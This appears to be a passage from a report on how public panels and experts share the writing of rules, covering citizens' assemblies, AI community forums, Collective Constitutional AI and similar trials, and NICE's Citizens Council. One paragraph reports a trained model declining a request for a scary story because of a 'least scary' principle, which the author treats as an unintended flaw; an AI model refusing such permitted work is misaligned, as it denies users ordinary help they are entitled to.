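The French Citizens' Convention for Climate involved experts much more. It followed the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun partly over a planned increase in the carbon tax. In 2019 the government asked 150 randomly chosen citizens how to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice." President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter," but in return he wanted texts that were ready to become law, which few lay people could write unaided.

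*“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) draws on the work of 30 researchers who watched the convention over nine months. Between sessions, the facilitators compiled the citizens' ideas, a group of 19 technical advisers assessed them, and six legal advisers put them into legal language. The citizens then started the next session by adjusting the rewritten text. Their final report had 460 pages and 149 measures.

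The committee that ran the convention probably had its greatest influence before any drafting began. It divided the work into housing, labor and production, transport, food, and consumption. These are all uses of energy, so the citizens largely did not discuss how France should produce it, including the role of nuclear power. The committee also invited the outside experts, and several times it did not follow up when citizens asked for particular people. When several experts spoke on the same subject, they usually took turns and could not challenge one another's evidence.

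The observers saw some experts overstep their role by pushing for certain measures or dismissing others, and facilitators did not always step in. Of the 65 citizens who answered a survey in the final session, 92 percent named the outside experts among the most important sources of their opinions, and 74 percent named the technical advisers. But for each of the groups around them, fewer than half said that group had suggested measures they had not thought of. These answers are only rough evidence, since most members didn't reply and people often forget where they got an idea.

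The citizens did sometimes make proposals that were not close to what most experts had suggested, such as lowering the speed limit on motorways from 130 to 110 kilometers per hour and regulating the food industry more tightly. Prominent organizers encouraged them to put their measures to a referendum, but 60 to 80 percent of the members voted against doing so for the technical proposals. Some feared that the referendum would become a vote on Macron, and others did not want to have to campaign. Members also often argued that the general public would be less "enlightened" than they had become by learning from experts, which is much the same attitude that experts are often accused of having toward lay people.

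The carbon tax is the hardest case to interpret. At the first session, 72 of 136 citizens surveyed supported raising it. During the second, a few citizens angrily interrupted economists who were presenting the arguments on both sides, and the convention never returned to the subject. By the end, 57 percent of those voting wanted to wait five years before discussing an increase. Giraudet and colleagues treat the episode as a sign of the citizens' independence. The citizens were certainly independent of the organizers, who had planned a working group on the tax. But a vocal minority had also cut short a briefing that the others might have found useful, and no rule about experts would prevent that kind of influence.

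Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the citizens remained fully responsible for the result. That is plausible for the choice of measures but less plausible for their details. Each citizen had worked on only about a fifth of the measures, and the citizens voted on the measures in 44 blocks, under rules they had learned a few hours earlier. They approved 43 blocks, all but one with at least 85 percent of the vote. A citizen could reject a measure only by rejecting its whole block. *Deliberating on Climate Action*, an earlier account of the convention, adds that the emphasis on consensus left little room for dissent.

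The experts also failed to work out whether the whole package would reach the 40 percent target, which nobody else could have done. They only rated each block's effect on emissions on a rough scale from low to high, and they gave the citizens these ratings just days before the vote. The equivalent for the trusted contact would be a panel whose lawyers polished every clause of the rule while nobody estimated how many needless alerts it would cause.

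The legal drafting did not protect the text from changes either. Macron rejected three measures, and the government reworked many of the rest into its own bill. A panel advising an AI company may therefore gain little from producing finished wording if the company's staff will rewrite it. It might do better to state what the rule must achieve and then check the company's draft.

### Panels on artificial intelligence

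The largest panels on how AI models should behave are the Community Forums that Meta runs with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. They use Deliberative Polling, in which a sample of the population answers a survey, reads a briefing, discusses the issue in small groups, questions experts and answers the survey again. Participants rate proposals but do not write them. This keeps experts from taking over the drafting of the conclusions, but it lets whoever writes the proposals control the options.

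In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals about chatbots, on questions such as whether a chatbot should use emotional cues, draw on a user's past conversations or be available for romantic relationships. According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), an advisory committee vetted the briefing, which gave arguments for and against each proposal. Participants agreed on questions in small groups, and panels of "competing experts" answered them in front of everyone. The committee also supplied many of these experts, so the briefing and the panels could easily have missed the same things.

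Participants generally came away with a better opinion of AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) gives figures for ten national groups in the 2023, 2024 and 2025 forums. In every group, the share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose, by 1.1 to 11.8 percentage points. Participants may have learned about benefits they had not known about, or the tone of an event organized with an AI company may have influenced them. Trying a chatbot may also have changed some participants' opinions. In the 2023 American group, the share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5 to 71.3 percent.

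Chang and colleagues also surveyed a control group of 1,108 people who did not take part. Comparing them with the participants can show whether opinions changed because of something in the news. It can't show whether the briefing or the discussions changed participants' minds, because the control group had neither.

Participants also became more critical of some aspects of AI after the forums. After the 2023 event, more people in all four countries agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data, with increases of over 11 points in Spain and the United States. In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses, which Meta sells, and became much more opposed to glasses that automatically select what to record.

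| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Opposed before | Opposed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses record only when the user tells them to | 72.5% | 85.5% | 8.5% | 3.4% |
| Glasses choose what to record but ask first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 29.4% | 32.9% |
| Glasses always process the surroundings and decide what to record | 18.2% | 16.0% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| Users decide how to use the glasses in public | 59.2% | 67.9% | 19.0% | 17.9% |
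| No rules on using the glasses in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | 47.9% | 64.5% |
| Workplaces and schools decide about use there | 62.7% | 80.4% | 20.6% | 8.5% |

Some of these changes reflect people forming an opinion where they had none. Support for letting users decide in public rose by 8.7 points, while the share without an opinion fell by 9.0 points and the average rating hardly moved. Opinion did shift on workplaces and schools, where support rose sharply and opposition fell by more than half.

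The participants were good at saying what mattered to them and at finding exceptions. They objected to constant recording because it intrudes on bystanders, but many would accept it in an emergency or for a blind user who needs the glasses to read text aloud. This resembles the conflict in the alert norm, where users want control but may also want help when they are unable to ask for it.

They did less to settle what a rule should contain. Most participants wanted users to decide for themselves in public, and most also rejected having no rules. These views are compatible if users choose within limits, but setting those limits was not part of the format. Many participants also expected the technology to handle autonomous recording better in ten years, a prediction engineers are better placed to make.

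The 2025 forum added a chatbot that answered only from the briefing materials. Participants could put questions to it in advance, and 56.5 percent did. Limiting the chatbot to those materials makes it less likely to mislead people, but it also extends the influence of whoever wrote them, because anyone who asks about a topic the materials leave out has to wait for the human experts. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes the public's feedback as a complement to what the company hears from experts, academics and other stakeholders.

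Belgium gave citizens more freedom over what to say. During its 2024 presidency of the Council of the European Union, it convened a panel on AI that met over three weekends. Missions Publiques ran the panel and briefed the experts, and the panel had an oversight committee. According to Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, the members produced a vision of what is and is not desirable in AI's development rather than a list of recommendations. Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024) reports that the first of the panel's nine messages was that AI should help human workers without replacing them.

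That clearly answers a question about aims, but it doesn't settle how much efficiency to give up for the sake of a job. The Belgian messages are easier to attribute to the citizens but leave most of the hard choices to others, while the French measures are precise, but lawyers supplied much of their wording. The Belgian panel was still useful for setting an agenda. According to a notice from the Press Club in Brussels, the panel's members were concerned about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment, and EU policy did not sufficiently reflect either concern. Judging whether the law really falls short on deepfakes is partly up to lawyers, but a panel can raise the question.

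In November 2025, the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland, held a four-day citizens' assembly with democracy researchers from the University of Geneva and an organization called Demoscan. The assembly drew up proposals for political authorities. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* mentions an accompanying survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland, which outsiders can compare with the assembly's views. An AI center can easily find knowledgeable speakers, but it also has a stake in how society treats AI research, so it was wise to share the work with people who study democracy.

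### Telling learning from deference

A panel can reasonably defer to clinicians on a prediction, such as how often an alert helps, but much less on a trade-off. A survey that measures only whether people support the norm would mix their views on the prediction with their views on the trade-off.

Testing what people know does not show whether they changed their minds because they learned something or because they deferred to the experts. Thompson and colleagues cite one study of deliberative polls in which gains in knowledge had no effect on opinions, and another in which those who knew least at the start changed their opinions most. The least informed may have changed most because they had the most to learn or because they were the readiest to defer. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 2,793 people to tables at 19 American town hall meetings.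 People's opinions responded to the arguments they heard, and the ideology of the others at the table did not polarize them. This makes simple conformity among participants less likely, but they may still have deferred to whoever prepared the information.

Disagreement with experts is just as hard to interpret as agreement. The French citizens who dropped the carbon tax did not defer to the economists, but they may not have learned much from them either.

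A more direct test would give panels the same question but different briefings. Clinicians might write one briefing on the trusted contact, and privacy lawyers and suicide attempt survivors another, with the same statistics in both. Members would say how many needless alerts they would accept for each additional person in danger before the briefing, after it, and after the discussion. If the panels ended up with similar answers, it would matter little who wrote the briefing. If each panel moved toward the views of the people who wrote its briefing, the company should not treat either answer as the public's considered judgment. The differences between the Scottish juries suggest that one panel per briefing would not be enough, so the organizers would need to run several panels with each briefing and assign people to them at random.

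## Trials that split the writing of AI rules between public and experts

The citizens' panels on AI did not write rules. Since 2023, several research teams have tried to produce rules for chatbots by dividing the work between lay people and experts. The trials differ in who goes first, who edits whose work and who checks the result.

### A draft that goes back and forth

For *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), Konya, Schirch and colleagues asked Americans how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. The work was part of an OpenAI program on democratic inputs to AI. It used collective dialogues, structured online discussions in which people read about a topic, answer open questions, and vote on one another's answers. With hundreds of participants, each person votes on only a small share of the answers, so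 software predicts the missing votes. Konya works for Remesh, the company whose platform hosted the dialogues.

Each of the three runs had five steps.

1. Between 250 and 300 people discussed the topic.
2. OpenAI's model GPT-4 turned the answers with the broadest support into 30 to 40 possible clauses, and the organizers chose 7 to 15 of them as a first draft.
3. Experts such as doctors, medical researchers and United Nations staff criticized the draft, and the organizers revised it.
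4. Another 250 to 300 people explained what worried them about the new version, and the organizers revised it again.
5. Another 1,000 people voted on each clause and on the whole policy.

To find answers with broad support, the software ranked them by bridging agreement, which is the level of agreement in whichever group agrees least. If a_1 to a_N are the shares of N groups that agree with an answer, its bridging agreement is

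b = min(a_1, ..., a_N).

In the vaccine dialogue, for example, two answers each had 55 percent agreement overall. The first was that the assistant should give all available information and refer people to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Agreement with it ranged from 46 percent among the youngest participants to 63 percent among the oldest. The second was that the assistant should report that there is a debate and set out the arguments. At least 51 percent of every group by age, religion or sex agreed with it. The second answer ranks higher because its lowest support in any group was higher. Ranking answers this way protects minorities, but it also lets one small group block an idea that most people like, and it favors ideas that offend nobody.

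Each run took about two weeks, and recruitment cost roughly $10,000. The final policies won 75 percent support for medical advice, 78 percent for vaccines and 81 percent for wars and conflicts. Support was between 70 and 75 percent even in the least supportive group by age, gender, religion, race, education or party. The vaccine policy had the support of 87 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans.

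The true figures are probably lower, because the participants liked AI more than most Americans do. In the medical run, 31 percent were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 10 percent in a Pew survey from the same year. Excited participants were also more likely to support the policy: 87 percent did, compared with 54 percent of the concerned ones. Weighting the groups to match Pew's figures would cut overall support from 75 to about 66 percent, which is still a clear majority.

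Support also varied a good deal between clauses.

| Clause | Policy | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Share no personal information without the user's clear consent | Wars and conflicts | 94% |
| Always suggest consulting a medical professional | Vaccines | 94% |
| Help the user call emergency services when a life is at risk | Medical advice | 79% |
| Respond kindly to a suicidal user and suggest a counselor, therapist or helpline | Medical advice | 76% |
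| Give approved instructions for urgent treatment such as CPR | Medical advice | 65% |
| Rank medical sources from society guidelines down to doctors' opinions | Medical advice | 64% |

The last clause came from the experts. An early draft told the assistant to use "trusted sources" without defining them, and the doctors supplied a ranking. This clause had the second-lowest support of the 11 medical clauses, although a slightly longer version in the vaccine policy got 73 percent. Few lay people can judge whether a summary of many studies deserves more trust than a single trial, so a low vote here is weak evidence about whether the doctors were right. The doctors improved the draft by spotting a gap in it, and it's not obvious what the public vote on their ranking added.

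One policy requires a chatbot to suggest a helpline to a suicidal user, and another requires "clear and unambiguous user consent" before the chatbot shares personal information. Neither settles whether a user who named a trusted contact in January has consented to a message about a conversation in June. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process looks for consensus and doesn't directly handle questions that somebody has to decide without it.

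### Separating wishes from predictions

A vote on a rule mixes what people want with what they expect to happen. Someone who voted against letting a chatbot give CPR instructions presumably didn't want people to die, but may have feared that the chatbot would get them wrong. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (*Chain of Alignment*, 2024) call this mixture normative-empirical conflation. They try to remove it by asking the public only for objectives and having experts work out which behavior would achieve them.

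A simplified version of their mathematics shows the problem. Let w(h, j) be how strongly person h wants objective j, and let Δp_h(j) be how much h expects an action, such as sending an alert, to change the chance of achieving it. Then h's support for the action is roughly

support(h) = Σ_j w(h, j) × Δp_h(j),

where Σ_j means adding up over all the objectives.

People who want the same things can still disagree in a poll because they predict different outcomes. In an invented example, Ana and Ben both care five times as much about keeping a user alive as about keeping a conversation private, so they give survival a weight of 1 and privacy a weight of 0.2. Both expect an alert to reduce the chance that the conversation stays private by 30 percentage points, which counts as 6 points after weighting. Ana thinks the alert raises the chance of survival by 10 points, so her total is 10 − 6 = 4,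 and she supports it. Ben thinks it raises the chance by only 2 points, so his total is 2 − 6 = −4, and he opposes it.

The remedy is to keep the public's weights but replace everyone's predictions with the best available one. If clinicians estimate that an alert raises the chance of survival by 8 points, the total is 8 − 6 = 2, and the chatbot should send the alert. This is the separate-premises rule from the formal models, applied to amounts instead of yes-or-no votes.

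Clinicians can't predict the effect of every reply a chatbot might write, so Konya and colleagues put rules between the objectives and the replies. Experts estimate how much following each rule helps each objective, and a language model checks how far a reply follows the rules. The "chain" in the title runs from the public's will to objectives, then to rules, then to behavior. The calculation assumes that the effects of the rules add up, which may not be true. For example, a rule to acknowledge distress and a rule to give detailed instructions might each help on their own, but together they could make the phone number a user needs hard to find.

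The team tried this on conversations about general mental health questions, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. They recruited about 600 members of the US public and seven mental health experts to produce the objectives. In a first dialogue, about 300 people wrote more than 1,000 statements proposing outcomes to achieve, outcomes to avoid, and values a chatbot should respect. GPT-4 condensed the statements with bridging agreement above roughly 50 percent into a list, which the experts revised in a workshop of one to two hours.

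About 300 people then voted on the revised list. An objective was kept if it had the support of more than 75 percent of people overall and more than 66 percent in every group. Konya and colleagues describe these cut-offs as somewhat arbitrary. The final list had five to seven each of good outcomes, bad outcomes and values for each kind of conversation. One good outcome for high-risk conversations was that the user avoids impulsive actions, and one of the values was compassion. Between 96 and 98 percent of participants supported each set as a whole.

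### From objectives to a score

Experts and GPT-4 then wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of conversation. For every rule and objective, several experts judged whether following the rule would make the objective more likely, less likely or neither. The rule's weight for that objective is the share who expected it to help minus the share who expected it to hurt. If four out of five experts expect it to help and one expects it to hurt, the weight is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The rule's overall weight is the average over all the objectives. Overall weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.65, so on average more experts expected each rule to help than to hurt.

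To score a reply, a language model grades how well it follows each relevant rule, from 1 (follows it) to −1 (breaks it). The score, which the researchers call a rule-based reward, is the weighted average of the grades:

reward = Σ_r (grade × weight) / Σ_r weight.

The next table applies the formula to three rules adapted from the trial, with invented weights and grades.

| Rule | Weight | Grade | Grade × weight |
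|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the user's distress immediately | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Give enough detail for the user to act at once | 0.4 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Avoid unsolicited advice on personal decisions | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.2 | | 0.3 |

The reward is 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25, so the reply serves the objectives slightly more than it frustrates them. A company could use such scores to train a model, block bad replies or test a model before release.

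The reward, however, leaves out the public's weights, w. Konya and colleagues drop them because, they argue, almost everybody supports every objective, so each weight is about 1. But nearly everyone can want two things without wanting them equally. Ana and Ben both want survival and privacy, but with equal weights the alert would score 8 − 30 = −22 instead of 2, and the formula would reject an alert that their own values favor.

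The second dialogue asked participants to rank the objectives, but only within each category. Good outcomes and values were separate categories, so nobody ranked a life saved against a value such as privacy. The reward does not use these rankings.

The method therefore relies on the public for questions about aims and on experts for questions about predictions, but it leaves trade-offs to be settled by default. For the trusted contact, the public might endorse both "people in danger get help" and "users control who learns of their distress." The clinicians writing the rule for when to send an alert would then have to choose the threshold themselves. A simple fix, at least on paper, would be to keep w in the formula and ask the public for its value. Asking for the ratio in the threshold formula would provide much the same information.

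### Whether the split explains the agreement

Support of 96 to 98 percent is far higher than the earlier policies received. Konya and colleagues compare it with 76 percent for a mental health policy from the process that inspired theirs, and they suspect that separating wishes from predictions made the difference. The 2023 trial had no separate policy on mental health, so the 76 percent is probably the vote on its single clause about mental health crises. If so, they are comparing a list of broad goals with one fairly specific instruction, which makes the comparison looser than it sounds.

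The researchers remark that "agreeing on objectives is easier than agreeing on policies." That could be because objectives contain no predictions, but vagueness is at least as good an explanation, since a vague objective commits people to less. Few people are likely to vote against compassion, whereas a rule about when to mention a helpline gives them something to object to.

Nobody in these trials varied both how precise the text was and whether it stated a goal or a rule, but an experiment that did could separate the two explanations. Four groups would each vote on one text: a vague goal ("users in danger get help"), a precise goal ("find as many users in danger as possible, accepting up to 30 needless alerts for each additional one"), a vague rule, or a precise rule. If separating wishes from predictions matters, the goals should win more support than equally precise rules. If vagueness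 matters more, the precise goal should lose most of its advantage over the precise rule.

The participants' optimism about AI matters less here than it did in 2023. Only 19 percent of them were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52 percent of Americans in Pew's survey. But when the researchers compared people with different attitudes to AI, support was at least 92 percent in every group they checked, so reweighting the sample would change the result very little. Reweighting can't correct for the possibility that people with serious worries about AI were less willing to sign up for the study.

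The objectives were also only partly the public's work. GPT-4 wrote the first version, and the experts revised it to make it clearer and, they hoped, truer to what people had said. The second vote was meant to catch any change in meaning, but participants voted only on the revised text. Someone can approve a revised objective and still have preferred the original, especially when both are broad. Publishing the two versions side by side would show what the experts had changed, and a vote between them would be a better test wherever the meaning had shifted.

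The expert stage isn't always necessary. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a similar process in which Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders answered questions and rated one another's answers. A language model turned the points of agreement into joint statements, and the participants voted on them. No outside experts revised the text. The peacebuilders already knew the subject, and writing a statement of common ground doesn't require predicting how a chatbot's reply will affect a person in crisis.

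### What the experts' ratings can show

To test the reward, mental health experts rated how well 65 chatbot replies served the objectives. The correlation between their average ratings and the reward was 0.841, where 1 would be a perfect match. With so few replies, the 95 percent interval is wide, roughly 0.75 to 0.90. Given a random pair of replies, one that the experts thought served the objectives and one that they thought did not, the reward scored the first one higher about 96 percent of the time.

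This is good evidence that a handful of written rules can reproduce a group of experts' judgments at low cost. It is much weaker evidence that the replies would help anyone. Mental health experts helped write the rules, estimated their effects, and rated the replies. If they all overrated the value of, say, acknowledging distress, the error would appear in both the reward and the ratings, and the correlation would be just as high. Averaging the ratings also hides disagreements like those among the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study. An independent check would be to ask users how they felt afterward, or to find out how many contacted a helpline.

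The experts' weights made almost no difference. When the researchers counted every rule equally, the correlation fell only to 0.833. In the worked example, the plain average of the grades is 0.17, not far from the weighted score of 0.25. A company could probably skip the weighting when experts think every rule helps, but not when some rules help one objective and damage another.

Konya and colleagues also checked whether experts' personal support for a rule predicted how useful the rule was for identifying good replies. The experts stated their support before estimating the rule's effects, and it did not predict usefulness (average correlation −0.17). Their estimates of the effects did slightly better (0.23), as did their ratings of the rule's importance after they had thought about those effects (0.29). All three correlations are weak and rest on a small number of rules, but they give some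 reason to ask clinicians what specific effects a rule will have before asking whether they support it.

The researchers also asked whether a language model could replace the clinicians in estimating what each rule would achieve. GPT-4 agreed with the experts about as well as one expert agreed with another, but less well than a majority of several experts did. It did better than its predecessor, and today's models may well beat the majority. But because the measure is agreement with clinicians, a model that predicted the effects on users better than clinicians do would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

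### Letting the public decide cases

*Chain of Alignment* has the public start with general goals and leaves particular replies to experts. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose nearly the reverse, with experts identifying which facts about a situation matter and the public judging what the chatbot should do in particular situations.

The trial began with 33 legal questions, many of them from an online forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company who sells users' data asks for a legal strategy. In August 2023, 20 legal experts met in six workshops to discuss which kind of reply would suit each question and what that depended on. For the game company, they wanted to know where it operates, whether children play its games, what kind of data it sells, and whether its advertisers also collect data. GPT-4 then wrote new versions of the question that differed on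 one of these points. In one version the advertisers collect nothing, in another they collect data separately, and in a third they share it with the company.

Members of the public would then see a case with five possible replies: a warning about the content policy, a refusal, a general answer, a specific answer and a follow-up question. They would rate how appropriate each reply was and how likely it was to harm them or anyone else who asked the same thing. They could also edit cases that made no sense. Feng and colleagues describe this stage as a plan and report no ratings, so the trial shows that lawyers can supply useful distinctions, but it doesn't show how lay people would use them.

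For the trusted contact, clinicians might say that it matters whether the user has a plan, how recent any attempt was, and whether the contact is part of the problem. Lay people could then decide whether the chatbot should send an alert, ask for permission first or offer a helpline. Deciding case by case makes trade-offs hard to avoid, because someone who supports both safety and privacy still has to choose when a 19-year-old describes a plan and begs the chatbot not to tell her mother.

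To judge whether an alert is appropriate, people have to guess what it will do, and they can't answer the questions about harm without making such guesses. This is the weakness that Konya and colleagues set out to fix. Each case could include clinicians' estimates, for instance that an alert in such circumstances helps about half the time. The public would then judge the outcome without having to predict it. The experts would keep some influence because they would choose which features vary between cases, and a panel can't respond to a difference that never appears. If no clinician thinks to vary whether the user's family is violent, the resulting norm may not account for it.

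Some evidence suggests that decided cases convey a group's standards better than written rules do. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) recruited 35 people from three Reddit communities to decide whether to keep or remove comments, and 60 people from two demographic groups to rate how toxic posts were. Some decisions relied on written guidelines and others on similar past cases. With past cases, human decisions matched the group's known judgments more often in four of the five groups, by 16 to 23 percentage points. For language models, the gain was 21 to 33 points.

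The gains appeared only when past cases determined the outcome. When people read the cases but decided freely, there was no significant improvement. So a company that gave its staff the public's verdicts only as background reading might gain little. Content moderation is also easier than handling a suicidal crisis in one respect, because a group's past decisions largely define the right answer in moderation. If a panel misjudged how often alerts help in a crisis, a chatbot that followed its decisions would repeat the mistake.

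The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo compares the two approaches to judges' use of statutes and precedents. His *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who identified two handicaps in making rules for the future: "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim." Experts can help with the ignorance of fact. Because aims are also indeterminate, a company should use the public's verdicts on cases to revise the objectives as well as apply them.

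### When company researchers do the editing

The best-known trial, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), had no separate expert group. Researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a small model on the result. The participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes.

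The researchers selected statements using a stricter form of bridging agreement. An algorithm grouped participants by how they voted, not by age or party, and found two groups. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agreed, the score would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. The researchers arrived at that cut-off by keeping as many ideas as Anthropic's existing constitution contained.

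The researchers also did much of the work that clinicians and lawyers did in the other trials. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, removed duplicates and irrelevant proposals, merged similar ones, and reworded the rest so that the training method could use them. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They worked independently at several stages, settled differences by consensus, and published their data and most of their choices, so outsiders can see how they got from the votes to the final 75 principles.

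The researchers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a model can't report anything merely by having a principle about it. That was a correct technical judgment about training in 2023, but it meant that participants never voted on whether a chatbot should contact outsiders about a user. By the same reasoning, the researchers would have removed a proposal to alert a user's trusted contact, such as a friend, which OpenAI now offers as a product feature. When experts find a proposal impossible with current tools, they could still let the public vote on it and pass the result to the people who build the product.

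Most of the surviving principles are broad, and some conflict. One favors the response that "least invades privacy," another the response least likely to let a person come to harm through inaction, and a third the response that most respects human autonomy. Each is easy to accept on its own, but a chatbot deciding whether to send an alert can't fully satisfy all three. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model and acknowledge that choosing between conflicting principles needs much more human input.

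People also disagreed about statements that were close to pure value judgments, with little or no prediction in them. One was that AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won enough support in both groups, so the selection method left the question out. The high level of consensus in the final document therefore comes partly from discarding whatever people disagreed about, even though norms often have to settle such disagreements.

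The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. But the researchers had no direct measure of how closely it followed those principles, and some effects were probably unintended. One principle was to choose the response that is "least scary." When someone requested a very scary story about death, the model declined, whereas the comparison model wrote one. Few people who voted for that principle can have meant to rule out scary stories. Testing it on a few requests would have revealed the problem, and the participants could then have voted on a better version.

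The public's document also had no close equivalent of Anthropic's principle against posing as a medical authority. The researchers had initially offered a similar statement about professional advice, but nothing like it appears among the final principles. A clinician reviewing the draft would probably have asked why it was missing.

### Rules drafted by clinicians and lawyers

More recent work has focused on helping experts draft rules. For *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) observed nine clinicians who took part in 19 online workshops with OpenAI and outside researchers from January to April 2024 to write rules for conversations about mental health. The clinicians spent a lot of time arguing over wording, which several thought was a poor use of their expertise. They did better when they had sample conversations to look at, because a recurring mistake was an obvious candidate for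 a rule. They were most frustrated that they couldn't see what their rules did. One said of a promising rule, "it may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize."

The researchers then built an editor in which experts draft rules together and immediately see how a model replies when it follows them. Ten mental health experts and 12 legal experts, working in eight small groups, tried both this editor and a simpler version that lacked the sample conversations and some other features. Of the statements they wrote with the full editor, 51.9 percent were new compared with OpenAI's Model Spec, Claude's 2023 constitution and an earlier set of legal principles. With the simpler version, 18.2 percent were new.

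This shows that experts can see gaps in the companies' documents, but new rules aren't necessarily better. Other experts in the same field rated the policies from both versions about equally. Some of the new ideas may also have come from the full tool, which suggested rules based on the experts' edits to replies, and the groups accepted every suggestion. Group members rarely challenged one another, perhaps out of politeness, so a group could easily have kept a rule without testing the reasons for it.

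Many of the new rules required the model to ask for more information before helping. One group of clinicians wanted it to ask how long a problem had lasted and what the user had already tried, and lawyers wanted it to ask where the user lived. This fits the HealthBench results on missing information. Other rules gave procedures for a crisis, and one group wrote that the model should provide crisis contacts "succinctly and without much additional text." The experts in *Chain of Alignment* had wanted replies in high-risk conversations to be detailed enough for the user to act on immediately. A careful drafter could reconcile this demand for detail with the other group's preference for brevity, but only a test could show which helps people more.

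Two groups of clinicians considered when a chatbot should break confidentiality, which is the question the trusted contact raises. Therapists must sometimes break confidentiality, for example when a client is in immediate danger, and they normally explain this at the start. One group listed situations that could require it, including suicidal thoughts and urges. The other wanted the chatbot to explain early on when it would break confidentiality, invite questions about the limits, and remind the user if one of those situations arose. The early explanation is valuable because it warns users before they say something they might regret.

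It also applies a profession's existing answer to a trade-off question to a new setting. A therapist knows the client, has a legal duty and can judge whether a passing thought is a serious threat, while a chatbot may have millions of users and a detector that is usually wrong about the people it flags. Several lawyers similarly argued that their profession's rules don't apply to an AI system. The clinicians disagreed about whether a chatbot should act like a therapist at all. The public can reasonably expect to decide whether a chatbot should have the same exceptions to confidentiality as a therapist.

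Experts also have a stake in some of these rules. The new statements often told the model to send users to a human professional. One group of lawyers wanted the model to answer questions about what a user can do but refer questions about what the user should do to a lawyer. That may be wise, since a model can miss facts that a lawyer would ask for. It also protects lawyers' work, and someone who can't afford a lawyer may prefer an imperfect answer to a referral. Feng and colleagues see a benefit for experts in being able to shape how AI affects their own jobs. That influence is also a reason to have people who depend on free advice review the referral rules.

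Feng and colleagues suggest that groups of lay people and groups of experts could draft policies in parallel, and that organizers would then combine the results. They don't specify what should happen when the two conflict. For example, clinicians might want an AI to alert a contact whenever a user mentions a suicidal urge, while the lay groups might want an alert only when the user has a plan. Both would accept a merged rule like "alert a contact when there is a serious risk", but it wouldn't settle whether an urge without a plan should trigger an alert. It would be more useful to keep both versions and have the lay groups choose between them after the experts estimate the effects of each.

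## Health bodies that separated value questions from technical ones

The trials on AI rules ran for weeks or months, too short to show how well a division of labor works once an institution has to operate under it. Public health bodies in the United Kingdom have been trying such divisions for more than 20 years. Three of their attempts left good records of who framed the question, who made the final decision, and whether anyone had to explain rejecting the advice.

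### The Citizens Council at NICE

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a public body founded in 1999, advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments to pay for. Its committees ask how much a treatment costs for each quality-adjusted life year (QALY) it adds. A year in full health counts as one QALY and a year in poor health as a fraction of one. Because the budget is limited, paying for an expensive drug leaves less money for other patients' care. Economists can estimate the cost per QALY, but they can't determine from that estimate whether a QALY should count for more when it goes to a child, a dying patient or someone with a rare disease.

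NICE accepted that its advisers were well qualified to make scientific judgments but had no special legitimacy to impose their own social values. It thought the values it applied should broadly be those of the people who use and pay for the health service. In 2002 it therefore set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public, who served for three years. They met for two or three days at a time, heard from experts with different views, and answered a question that NICE had set. Their topics included age, rarity and severity. In January 2008, NICE asked them whether its committees should take the severity of a disease into account and, if so, how.

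The Council's topics usually came from NICE's committees, when their work required a value judgment (Haslam, 2016, *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of social value judgements*). The Council never appraised treatments. NICE published each of the Council's reports for comment, and its Board then decided how to use the findings. The Council's conclusions fed into *Social Value Judgements*, which set out the principles that the committees had to follow.

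NICE therefore framed the question, and its Board made the final decision. Shah, Cookson and colleagues (2011), in *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health and health care*, list the Council as one of many influences on the Board, along with government policy, research and the Board members' own experience. (Three of the four researchers had held posts at NICE or sat on its committees.) The principles required NICE to respond to comments on its draft guidance, but did not require the Board to explain why it had set aside the Council's advice.

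The Open University evaluated the Council's early meetings and found that members deliberated more as NICE changed the format, though important problems remained. A research director at NICE praised the Council's 2014 report for using the members' own words rather than academic terminology.

### Rules that grew up outside the principles

The Council could tell NICE that a value mattered, but NICE also needed to know how much it mattered. NICE and the health department jointly funded two studies that ended in 2008. According to Shah and colleagues, the studies concluded that the public probably did want some people's QALYs to count for more, but left it uncertain how to set the weights.

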